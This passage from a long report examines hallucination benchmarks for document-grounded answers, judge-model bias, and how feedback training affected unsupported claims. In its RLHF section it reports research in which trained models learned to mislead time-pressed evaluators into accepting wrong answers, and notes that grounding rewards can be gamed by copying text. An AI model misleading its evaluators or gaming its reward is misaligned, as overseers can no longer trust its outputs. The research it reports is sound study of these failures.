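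The numbers are small, and the inputs were short lists of facts instead of documents. The person who made the final decisions could also see the judges' explanations, and the counts would leave out errors that both the annotator and the judges missed. For this reason, Priyanka and colleagues treat their sensitivity figures as upper bounds.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when a correction uses one set of error rates for two models. He measured a judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The correction formula divides by J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For FACTS version 2, the two judges' average J is 0.36.

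In one of his tests, judges marked answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam questions. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, barely better than guessing. One comparison in this study that used shared error rates gave a confident result that the better model was worse. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

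Fiedler also ran simulations in which one model was truly 5 percentage points better than the other. The judge's J was 0.3 for the worse model. When its J was 0.6 for the better model, the shared correction gave a result further from the truth than the uncorrected verdicts did. He therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference before relying on a corrected comparison.

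Another method, PPI++, was more stable in these simulations. It starts from human labels on a sample of the model's own responses, then adjusts the result using the difference between the judge's rates on all the responses and on that sample. Suppose people find errors in 12% of 200 responses, and the judge flags 20% of those 200 but 22% of the full set. The full set seems slightly worse than the sample, so the simplest form of the method raises the estimate by 2 points, to 14%. PPI++ chooses the weight on this adjustment to reduce random error, so its estimate might be a little lower.

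The drawback is that every model needs new human labels, which Vectara wanted to avoid by using a classifier. But if a judge's error rates differ between models, its validation also goes out of date with each new model release.

### Judges that score their own responses

A judge may also favour its own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges gave their own responses an average advantage of 3.23%, but this figure is hard to interpret on its own because those responses may be better.

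The FACTS results give a rough estimate of how much models favor their own responses when judging. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each judged responses from all three models. Before disqualifications, they accepted an average of 82.9% of their own responses and 80.9% of one another's, a difference of about 2 percentage points. Differences in response quality and judge strictness cancel out because each model counts equally in both averages, as author and as judge.

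Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate favouritism from quality. Their regression predicts the score a judge gives to a response from:

- the human score for that response
- how strict the judge is in general
- whether the judge wrote the response itself
- whether a model from the same family wrote it
- the quality being rated, such as faithfulness or completeness

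The third one measures self-preference. In one of its illustrations, two responses both have a human score of 0.5. The judge gives its own response 0.65 and the other model's 0.40, so its self-preference is 0.25. Comparing average scores would understate self-preference if the judge's own responses were worse than the others, and overstate it if they were better.

The study applied the method to 5,364 responses from nine models, which also served as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most scores lay between 0.90 and 1, but this was about the size of the gap between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores.

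On faithfulness, the measure closest to grounding, Mistral Large favoured its own responses more than it did on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. Most judges favoured themselves less on summaries than on open-ended questions, so an average over all tasks may overstate this bias for document work. The method also depends on the human scores. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance, averaging 0.28 where 1 is perfect.

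An advantage of 2 or 3 points can decide which of two close competitors ranks higher, but it is much smaller than the gap of more than 20 points between the scores GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same o1-mini responses. A score therefore depends heavily on how strict the judges are, even when they come from several companies.

### New judges, same prompts

Google's change of FACTS judges in 2025 lowered every score that can be compared. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, gives first-version scores for five models that Cheng and colleagues also tested with the second version:

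| Model | Version 1 score | Version 2 score | Failures in version 1 | Failures in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 74.2% | 12.2% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3% | 69.9% | 14.7% | 30.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.1% | 56.1% | 20.9% | 43.9% |
| o3 | 69.9% | 36.2% | 30.1% | 63.8% |
| o4-mini | 62.1% | 29.3% | 37.9% | 70.7% |

The prompts were the same, but the judges, their instructions and possibly the rule for disqualifying answers had changed, so the lower scores don't mean the models got worse. Some models may also have run with different settings, since the version 1 scores for o3 and o4-mini come from their high reasoning setting.

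The test set of 320 responses gives an idea of how much the judges alone contributed. The three old judges flagged an average of 14% of these responses and the two new ones 30%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's instructions may have differed from those it had on the original leaderboard. The true rate was 21%, so the old judges were too lenient on this set and the new ones too strict.

The scores fell by between 14 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 34 points, for o3. Failures rose by a factor of 1.9 to 2.1 for all five models, and the models' order stayed the same. The new judges flagged about twice as many of the 320 test responses as the old ones did, so greater strictness towards every model could account for most of the change. Favouritism seems a less likely explanation. One new judge is a Gemini model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the fewest points, but the other is OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI's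 two models lost the most.

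## How scores changed between 2023 and 2026

Published scores from different years show whether newer models are better only if the documents, the prompt and the judge stayed the same. The lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard was 3.0% in November 2023, 0.6% in August 2025, 3.3% in November 2025 and 1.8% in March 2026. Vectara changed the judge between the first and second figures and the articles between the second and third, so the fall to 0.6% and the rise to 3.3% are not evidence that models improved and then got worse.

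### Vectara's original board

Vectara's table of August 2025, which Ecosyste.ms copied, includes models from 2023, 2024 and 2025. HHEM-2.1 scored all of them on summaries of the same short documents, so the table can show a trend without any change of judge. These are the rates for one prominent model per developer and year:

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 1.8% | GPT-4o: 1.5% | GPT-5 (high): 1.4% |
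| Google | PaLM 2: 14.1% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 9.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview): 2.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2: 17.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 4.6% | Claude Opus 4.1: 4.2% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 5.9% | Llama 3.3 70B: 4.0% | Llama 4 Maverick: 4.6% |

Google and Anthropic improved a lot, but they started from much higher rates than OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's improvement came in 2024, between Claude 3 Sonnet (16.3%) and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.6%). All the later Claude models in the table have rates between 4.2% and 4.9%. Google's lowest rate was 0.7%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, and both releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the table had higher rates.

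The rates for OpenAI's main models hardly changed on Vectara's test, which uses summaries of short news articles. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by 0.4 percentage points, or three or four summaries out of 831. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older and weaker than GPT-4 at most tasks, had a rate of only 1.9%. But in OpenAI's internal tests of closed-domain hallucination, GPT-4 did far better than the latest GPT-3.5 model. The results may differ because OpenAI used harder prompts or because Vectara tested a later version of GPT-3.5.

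Some developers' newer models added unsupported claims more often than their older ones. DeepSeek's rate rose from 2.4% for V2.5 to 3.9% for V3 and 8.0% for the March 2025 update of V3, then fell to 5.5% for V3.1 that August. Mistral Medium, also from August 2025, had a rate of 11.4%, compared with 4.1% for the older Mistral Large 2.

Ecosyste.ms also has a copy of the table from late April 2025. In mid-2025, between the two copies, Vectara added 22 entries, a few of them for the same model at different reasoning settings. The lowest rate on the board fell from 0.7% to 0.6%, but only three of the new entries had a lower rate than GPT-4, a model from early 2023 with a rate of 1.8%. Those three were Ant Group's Finix, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and GPT-5 at its high setting. Half of the new entries had rates of 4.5% or more.

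By August 2025, 27 entries had rates of 2.0% or less, and 15 of them fell between 0.6% and 1.5%, a difference of seven or eight summaries out of 831. At that sample size, a rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so chance could explain most of the order within this group. HHEM may also have missed subtler errors, so the low rates don't show that these models had nearly stopped making unsupported claims.

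### The replacement board

The new board dates only from November 2025. At launch, Vectara reported the lowest rate, 3.3%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and slightly higher rates for Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, which put it outside the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B were all above 10%.

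In Vectara's March 2026 table, Finix had the lowest rate, 1.8%, and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano had 3.1%. These figures are comparable with those from the launch if Vectara kept the same version of HHEM. Flash-Lite's 3.3% is higher than Finix's 1.8% by about 115 summaries out of 7,731, far more than chance would explain. It is higher than GPT-5.4 nano's 3.1% by only about 15 summaries, too few to rank the two models.

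The fall from 3.3% to 1.8% may not reflect progress made in those four months. Finix already led the old board in August 2025, before the new one existed. If Vectara tested the same version of Finix on both boards, the record fell because Vectara added an existing model to the new board.

The low rates of Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 nano suggest that small models can do better than large ones on long articles. On the old board, larger models in the GPT-5 family did better, with rates of 1.4% for the full model at its high setting, 3.2% for GPT-5 mini and 4.7% for GPT-5 nano. Small models may write shorter or more cautious summaries of long texts, which would lower their rate per summary. Testing this would require counting the claims in each model's summaries.

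The March table also doesn't include models released later in 2026, so it can't show whether the large models' high rates at the launch were temporary.

### FACTS scores by generation

The second version of FACTS Grounding gives a clearer comparison between generations, because Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models with the same prompts and judges. Higher scores are better here. Each margin is the 95% confidence interval:

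| Developer | Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 45.6% ± 2.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 50.0% ± 2.3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1% ± 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8% ± 2.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Sonnet (thinking) | 61.8% ± 2.3 |
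| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% ± 3.3 |

Anthropic's Opus improved by about 7 points between versions 4.1 and 4.5, and its Sonnet improved by about 6 between versions 4 and 4.5, although Cheng and colleagues list only the newer Sonnet as using its thinking mode.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.2 points lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from supplied documents, a larger gap than the choice of prompts is likely to explain. It scored higher on questions answered from memory (76.4% versus 63.2%) and with web search (83.8% versus 63.9%). Its average across the four FACTS benchmarks was also higher (68.8% versus 62.1%), so the average alone does not show the decline on supplied documents.

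OpenAI's scores changed the most, with GPT-5 scoring 33 points above o3. The two were about equal on questions answered from memory (55.8% and 57.1%), so GPT-5 seems to be better than o3 at staying within a document but not at recalling facts. GPT-5 was also one of the judges and may have rated its own answers too highly, but the measured effect of self-preference is only a few points.

GPT-5.1 then scored 20 points below GPT-5 on the document test. It also scored 13 points lower on the memory test and 15 lower on the search test, so the decline was not specific to documents. GPT-5.1 may have scored lower because it ran with less reasoning, but the results table lists a thinking mode only for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so this is unconfirmed.

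OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.2, reversed the drop. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest reported that it scored 76.17% on Kaggle's FACTS Grounding board, the highest at the time. The newsletter also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 46.86% on the FACTS test with images, which matches the 46.9% that Cheng and colleagues published, so its figures probably come from the same set of benchmarks. If so, OpenAI's score went from 70% to 50% to 76% over three successive models, and a user who always switched to the newest one would have had a less reliable tool for documents after the first switch.

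### FaithJudge's overall rates

Tamber and colleagues also combined each model's FaithJudge results into an overall hallucination rate, based on 511 responses. The rate was 14.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (76 faulty responses) and 15.9% for GPT-4o (81). By this measure, as on Vectara's original board, OpenAI made little or no progress from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

GPT-4o did improve on GPT-3.5 Turbo in another document task. In tests by Ming and colleagues, it reported contradictions between passages far more often. A model can become much better at following instructions about a document while its summaries contain no fewer unsupported claims.

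The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for 12 models. The table compares eight of them with their rates on Vectara's original board. Some of the releases differ slightly between the two tests:

| Model | FaithJudge | Original Vectara board |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 9.8% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.5% | 0.8% |
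| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.7% | 4.3% |

Newer models generally did better on FaithJudge. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 each had 61 faulty responses, 20 fewer than GPT-4o, though a difference of that size is hard to distinguish from chance with only 511 responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a much clearer lead, with only 32.

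The weaker models were the same on both tests, apart from DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Small had the four highest rates on FaithJudge and rates above 3% on Vectara's board. The May 2025 version of R1 had the highest rate of the 12 models on Vectara's board but the third lowest on FaithJudge. FaithJudge includes questions and structured data as well as summaries, and R1 may handle those better than it handles summaries. R1's summaries on Vectara's board were also long, averaging 139 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

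### Reasoning models compared with others

R1 is a reasoning model, which its developer trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Vectara's launch results suggested that such models stick less closely to documents. Its announcement listed five models above 10% alongside Gemini 3 Pro, and Vectara called all five "thinking models". But these models also differ from the leaders in size, training and probably the length of their summaries, so the list can't establish that reasoning raised their rates.

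The first version of FACTS Grounding offers better evidence for the claim. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 61.7%, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's later reasoning models o4-mini and o3 also scored below GPT-4o under the original judges, at 62.1% and 69.9%. Under the second version's judges, o3 scored 9 points below GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model released the same month.

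Other results show that reasoning models don't always score worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, scored 87.8% on the first version, 9 points above GPT-4o. GPT-5 beat both o3 and GPT-4.1 by more than 20 points on the second version. On FaithJudge, the three models with the lowest rates were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, all of which can reason before they answer.

*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from Jack Jiang's laboratory at the University of Hong Kong, ranked 37 models, including 15 reasoning models, on how well they controlled hallucinations in Chinese. GPT-5 in thinking mode came first. The ranking combines factual errors with departures from the given context, so it is only weak evidence of how often models add unsupported claims when answering from documents.

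Comparisons between different models can't isolate reasoning, because developers change many other things from one model to the next. It is more informative to run one model at two settings. Vectara's table of August 2025 contains three such comparisons, all scored by HHEM-2.1 on the same short documents:

| Model and setting | Hallucination rate | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4.9% | 84 words |
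| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1.4% | 96 words |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 6.8% | 82 words |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 5.1% | 79 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 4.4% | 98 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 4.5% | 100 words |

More reasoning clearly helped GPT-5, which made errors in about 41 summaries at its minimal setting and about 12 at its high one. It helped o4-mini less, and that model did slightly better at its default setting (4.6%) than at its high one. It made no measurable difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

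These comparisons cover only summaries of short texts. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect on questions that the document doesn't answer, where Qwen models usually gave more false answers with reasoning on. Reasoning may help a model check details that are in a text but also lead it to an answer that the text doesn't support. That would fit both sets of results, but neither study tested it directly.

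### Explanations for the higher rates

Some reasoning models had much higher rates than closely related models. DeepSeek developed R1 and V3 from the same base model, but on Vectara's original leaderboard the first R1 had a rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for V3. Qwen's early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had a rate of 16.1%, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B had 3.0%.

One proposed explanation is that reasoning models write longer answers, which leaves more room for errors. The published summary lengths allow a rough test. Suppose that a model has a rate of p, and that another model writes summaries k times as long with the same chance of error per word. If errors are independent, the second model's expected rate is:

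1 − (1 − p)^k

QwQ's summaries averaged 202 words, about three times the average of 68 for Qwen2.5-32B. The extra length alone would raise the share of summaries with unsupported claims from 3.0% to about 8.6%. That accounts for less than half of the difference between the two models, and even less if errors cluster in the same summaries.

Length can't explain the first R1's rate, because its summaries were shorter than V3's, averaging 77 words compared with 88. The formula predicts a rate of about 3.4% for R1, but the actual rate was 14.3%. DeepSeek's May 2025 revision of R1 wrote summaries that were 80% longer, yet its rate fell to 7.7%. By the same calculation, its chance of error per word fell by about 70%. GPT-5 also wrote longer summaries at the high setting, while its rate dropped.

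Another explanation is that reasoning models draw more inferences and state them as facts. This is plausible on Vectara's new board, where models are instructed not to infer anything. A reasoning model might connect two parts of a technical manual and report the conclusion, which HHEM could mark as unsupported even if it were sensible. But this can't be confirmed from the rates, which don't separate errors by type. Models without built-in reasoning also make this mistake. Yu and colleagues found many inferences stated as fact in the RAGTruth responses, which came from older models.

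Someone could test the inference explanation by running one model on the long articles with reasoning on and off, then having people sort the errors by kind. If the explanation is right, inferences should make up a larger share of the errors with reasoning on. The three comparisons on the old board don't rule out this explanation, because that board used short articles and a prompt that did not explicitly forbid inference.

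Another possibility is that developers of reasoning models focused their training on other skills, such as mathematics and programming, and paid less attention to documents. This could explain why Gemini 3 Pro improved on memory and search but declined on grounding. It would also explain why R1's rate fell by almost half in a few months and why GPT-5 did much better than o3, even though all of these models reasoned before answering. The rise from 3.9% to 8.0% between V3 and its March 2025 update would also fit, since neither version writes out a long chain of reasoning first.

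All of this evidence is indirect, because developers changed the models in many ways at once and published scores don't show the effect of each change. The closest thing to a direct test is Zhang and colleagues' paired training of Llama-3.1-8B, which showed that the choice of training examples can have a large effect on a small model. To test the explanation for reasoning models, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model on the same reasoning tasks, with document examples added for only one.

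## What feedback training did to document errors

A common explanation for why hallucinations persist after feedback training is that raters cannot check a model's claims. When the model answers from a supplied document, though, a rater can find unsupported claims by reading the document. If the explanation is right, feedback training should remove nearly all unsupported claims in these tasks, and should reduce them far more than it reduces false statements about the world.

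The most direct evidence comes from InstructGPT, the family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 with its three-step method. It supports neither prediction.

### InstructGPT at each stage of training

Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its responses to closed-domain prompts, such as requests for summaries, and InstructGPT in 21%. On these figures alone, feedback training seems to have roughly halved the rate.

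OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of the models, also covers the stage in between, when the models had learned to imitate contractors' examples but had not yet learned from their rankings. OpenAI gives these results, combined across model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | After imitation | After feedback training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain responses with made-up information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
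| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Responses suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

Imitating examples that contractors wrote lowered the rate of made-up information by 33.6 percentage points compared with GPT-3. After the feedback stage, the rate was more than double the rate after imitation, an increase of 9.4 points. The models had therefore lost over a quarter of the improvement by the end of training.

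The two documents give the same figure for GPT-3 but different figures for InstructGPT, 21% in one and 17.2% in the other. Neither explains the difference. Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions with feedback, one of which also continued training on ordinary internet text, so the documents may report different versions. By either figure, the feedback-trained models made up information at least twice as often as the imitation models.

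TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with popular misconceptions, shows the opposite pattern. Imitation did not improve the score, and the feedback stage doubled it. Feedback thus seems to have reduced errors about the world, which raters may have trouble checking, but increased errors about a document, which they can check by reading. TruthfulQA may be a special case, though, since a careful rater can recognise or look up a well-known myth.

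### Doubts about the rise

The rise from 7.8% to 17.2% does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the imitation models may have made fewer errors simply by writing less. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a similar problem on a test of toxic language, where the imitation model's low toxicity could have come from very short or broken responses. On TruthfulQA, the largest imitation model answered truthfully 51.5% of the time but both truthfully and informatively only 27.1% of the time, so nearly half of its truthful answers were uninformative. If the chance of error per claim stayed the same, the feedback-trained models would have needed to make about 2.3 times as many claims per response to produce the rise in errors.

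The imitation model in the table also differs slightly from the model that OpenAI used to start the feedback stage. OpenAI trained the model in the table on the contractors' examples for 16 passes, but gave the starting model only two passes and mixed in 10% ordinary text. Some of the rise could therefore come from less training on those examples. OpenAI's usual version of InstructGPT also continued to train on internet text during the feedback stage, which may have encouraged unsupported additions.

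Results on a separate reading test, SQuAD 2.0, are mixed. It consists of questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer, and its score measures how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3, the imitation model 57.7, and the model with feedback training alone 43.7. Adding training on ordinary text to the feedback stage brought that last score back up to 59.9. At the smallest size, however, feedback training alone raised the score from the imitation model's 36.9 to 45.4. Long correct answers also lose points, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more unsupported claims.

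OpenAI's contractors produced the hallucination figures by marking whether each response contained made-up information. They found it in about a fifth of InstructGPT's responses. Despite these doubts, the figures show that people like those who supplied the rankings could recognize these errors when asked to look for them.

During training, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, which gave them less reason to punish unsupported claims. It reversed the order only for the final evaluations. Summaries and questions about a supplied text made up 6.8% of the prompts in the comparison data, so most rankings had nothing to do with documents. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, to save money. The reward model predicted contractors' choices correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and could easily have missed any signal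 about document errors in the rankings.

### How a reward model can favour an unsupported claim

A reward model gives each response a score, r. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a rater will choose:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The response that raters choose more than half the time gets the higher score, and the language model learns to write more like it.

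Suppose raters compare two summaries of the Lisbon library article, one grounded and one that adds a storm to explain the new roof. If 30% of raters notice that the article never mentions a storm and all choose the grounded summary, while the other 70% have no preference and split evenly, the grounded summary wins 65% of the comparisons. The reward model still learns to score the grounded summary higher, but by a smaller margin than if every rater had noticed.

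If 80% of the raters who miss the error choose the summary with the storm because they like its fuller explanation, the grounded summary wins only 44% of comparisons (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), and training pushes the model towards adding unsupported details.

Careless reading by raters would slow the removal of errors but wouldn't add any. For ratings to make unsupported claims more common, raters must like something that tends to come with those claims, such as detail, length or confidence. If the rise in InstructGPT's rate was real and came from the rankings, raters' inability to check facts can't explain it alone.

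### GPT-4's corrected responses

OpenAI used a different method to reduce document errors in GPT-4. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains the system card, describes how GPT-4 itself produced comparisons for the reward model:

1. GPT-4 responds to a prompt.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and response and lists any hallucinations.
3. If it finds some, it rewrites the response without them.
4. It checks the new response. If the list is now empty, OpenAI keeps the original and the rewrite as a pair. If not, the process repeats, up to five times.

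OpenAI added these pairs to the reward model's training data, with the rewrite marked as the better response. The two responses differ mainly in whether they contain the error, and no rater has to notice it, so the reward model gets a much clearer signal than it would from a ranking of several unrelated outputs.

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 29 points on closed-domain hallucinations and by 19 on open-domain ones. The larger gain on documents could mean that feedback works best where raters can check the answers, but it could also come from the synthetic pairs. GPT-3.5 had also been through feedback training, and the two models had different base models, so a better base model may have helped as well.

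The two gains are also hard to compare without the starting scores. If closed-domain accuracy rose from 60% to 89%, OpenAI removed about 73% of the errors. If open-domain accuracy rose from 75% to 94%, it removed 76%, although the gain in points was smaller. These scores are invented, but they are consistent with the published gains.

GPT-4 also judged responses in the closed-domain evaluation, alongside human evaluators. If it misses a certain kind of error when listing hallucinations, that error can remain in the "corrected" response, and GPT-4 may miss it again in the evaluation. The human evaluation provides some protection against this, but the reported figure doesn't separate human judgments from GPT-4's.

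The University of Hong Kong team's wider comparison fits the rater explanation a little better. In its Chinese-language tests, most models were better at sticking to the given context than at avoiding factual errors. Some of that advantage may have little to do with documents, because the faithfulness questions also test whether a model includes required keywords or keeps to a format, according to HKU Business School.

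### Other explanations and their predictions

At least four other explanations could account for the errors that remain. Each makes a prediction that would help to tell it apart from the others:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Raters could check the document but lack time | Errors that take longest to find survive most often, and raters choose grounded responses once someone marks the errors for them |
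| Raters like helpful additions from outside the document | Most surviving errors are true and useful, and raters still choose them after someone has marked them |
| Later training rewards other things | The rate rises after developers train on mathematics or programming, whatever the raters preferred |
| Judges miscount | Careful readers clear most of the responses that judges flag |

Judge error can explain only part of the problem. At low rates, false alarms may account for much of a model's measured score, but careful rereading of RAGTruth's responses revealed far more errors than the first labellers had marked. The InstructGPT figures came from people, so a judge model could not have inflated them.

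Raters' preference for benign additions doesn't explain most surviving errors either. Contradictions and false additions were common in FaithBench's difficult cases, and most of the errors that RAGTruth's labellers had missed were unsupported generalisations or mistakes in numbers or logic. A wrong passenger count doesn't help the reader, but raters may still like the detail or confidence of the sentence that contains it. This broader explanation has better support.

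Later training may increase these errors. *The Hallucination Dilemma* reports that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning significantly increases hallucinations, which matches the higher rates of some reasoning models. This can't explain InstructGPT's errors, because OpenAI trained those models before reasoning models existed. Still, optimising for one goal may also have undone progress on another in InstructGPT, because its contractors ranked helpfulness first.

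### What raters accept and prefer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used feedback training on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. They then gave evaluators only 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and compared these judgements with the known answers.

After feedback training, the models were better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for questions about passages and by 18.3% for programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead evaluators, but the reward model, which was a proxy for human approval, gave wrong answers higher scores when they were argued more persuasively.

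To find out whether the imperfect reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect one, which rewarded an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the passage questions, this training did not improve the explanations that came with the answers, so they were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". People in a hurry seem to judge an answer partly by the argument for it.

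This supports the explanation based on lack of time and makes it more worrying. When raters miss some errors at random, training reduces the rest. But if some errors are consistently harder to spot, training removes the obvious ones and rewards the model for the convincing ones. Human evaluators would also struggle to find the remaining errors, so a rate based on those evaluators' labels would be too low. However, the experiment measured wrong answers, which a model can reach by drawing a bad inference from accurate quotations, so it doesn't establish how often feedback training leads models to add invented details to a summary.

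Preferences have a similar weakness even when people aren't choosing between right and wrong answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) compared overall preference scores with judgements of specific kinds of error. The scores reflected many kinds but gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. Training a model on a single overall score therefore discourages those errors less than a developer might assume.

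The researchers also varied how assertive and how complex the outputs were. People preferred more assertive outputs, and assertiveness distorted their judgements about errors. "A storm had damaged the roof" sounds better informed than "the article does not explain the repairs", and a rater who hasn't just reread the article may trust it more. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that feedback training makes outputs disproportionately assertive, but they mainly studied the annotation and did not determine what reward models and learning algorithms might add.

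Instructions can instead push raters toward caution. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, even on simple questions. Asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. They suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had learned to do the same. If so, raters' preferences can be changed, and telling raters to check every claim against the document might likewise have reduced document errors.

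### Rewards aimed at grounding

A developer can reward a model directly for keeping to the document, instead of asking raters which response they prefer. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) did this for summaries in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. The reward came from an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, in this case the summary from the article. The method needs no human-written summary for comparison, so it works on any article.

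A model can earn a high reward for a poor summary. For example, "A library reopened" would earn one because it follows from the Lisbon news item, and so would any sentence copied from the item. Roit and colleagues warn that as consistency improves, summaries may become less informative or more extractive, meaning that they copy more of the source. Vectara's leaderboard has the same weakness, so this kind of training could improve a model's rank there without making the model more useful.

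Later researchers applied the idea to questions. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) combines artificial tasks with rewards that fixed rules can calculate, so it needs no human preference data. It uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works roughly as follows:

1. The model receives a document and a question and writes a group of candidate answers.
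2. The rules give each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. In the usual version, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.

Suppose a model writes four answers, three right and one unsupported. The right answers score 1 and the unsupported one scores 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and the unsupported one about −1.73. Training therefore pushes the model strongly away from a rare error, and no rater has to compare the answers. If all four were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question.

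Developers can also use grounding rewards when training models to reason. The method in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, as Paper Notes' *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* describes it, gives the model one reward for a correct final answer and another for each sentence of its reasoning. Vectara's HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence with evidence such as Wikipedia passages. The sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. The method therefore penalizes contradictions but not unsupported additions. To discourage additions too, a developer would have to give them a negative score.

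### Ant Group's insurance model

*An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained a model called INS-S1 to score well on Vectara's test. The researchers report a hallucination rate of 0.6% for the 32-billion-parameter version, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, the model they started from.

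INS-S1 is probably the model that led Vectara's original board as Finix, or a closely related one. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* lists Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B with the same size and rate, and *Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language* (2025) refers to Finix-S1 as the company's insurance model.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model imitated examples of four basic skills:

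- declining to answer when the evidence is missing
- picking out the right passage from among distractors
- summarising
- checking a finished answer for unsupported claims

Ant also made question-and-answer examples from insurance FAQs. A language model checked each one, and those that failed became examples of when to refuse. In a trial on the smaller Qwen3-14B, these two sets of examples raised a factuality score from 74.8 to 88.4, closing more than half the gap to 100 before any reinforcement learning. InstructGPT also gained a lot from imitation alone.

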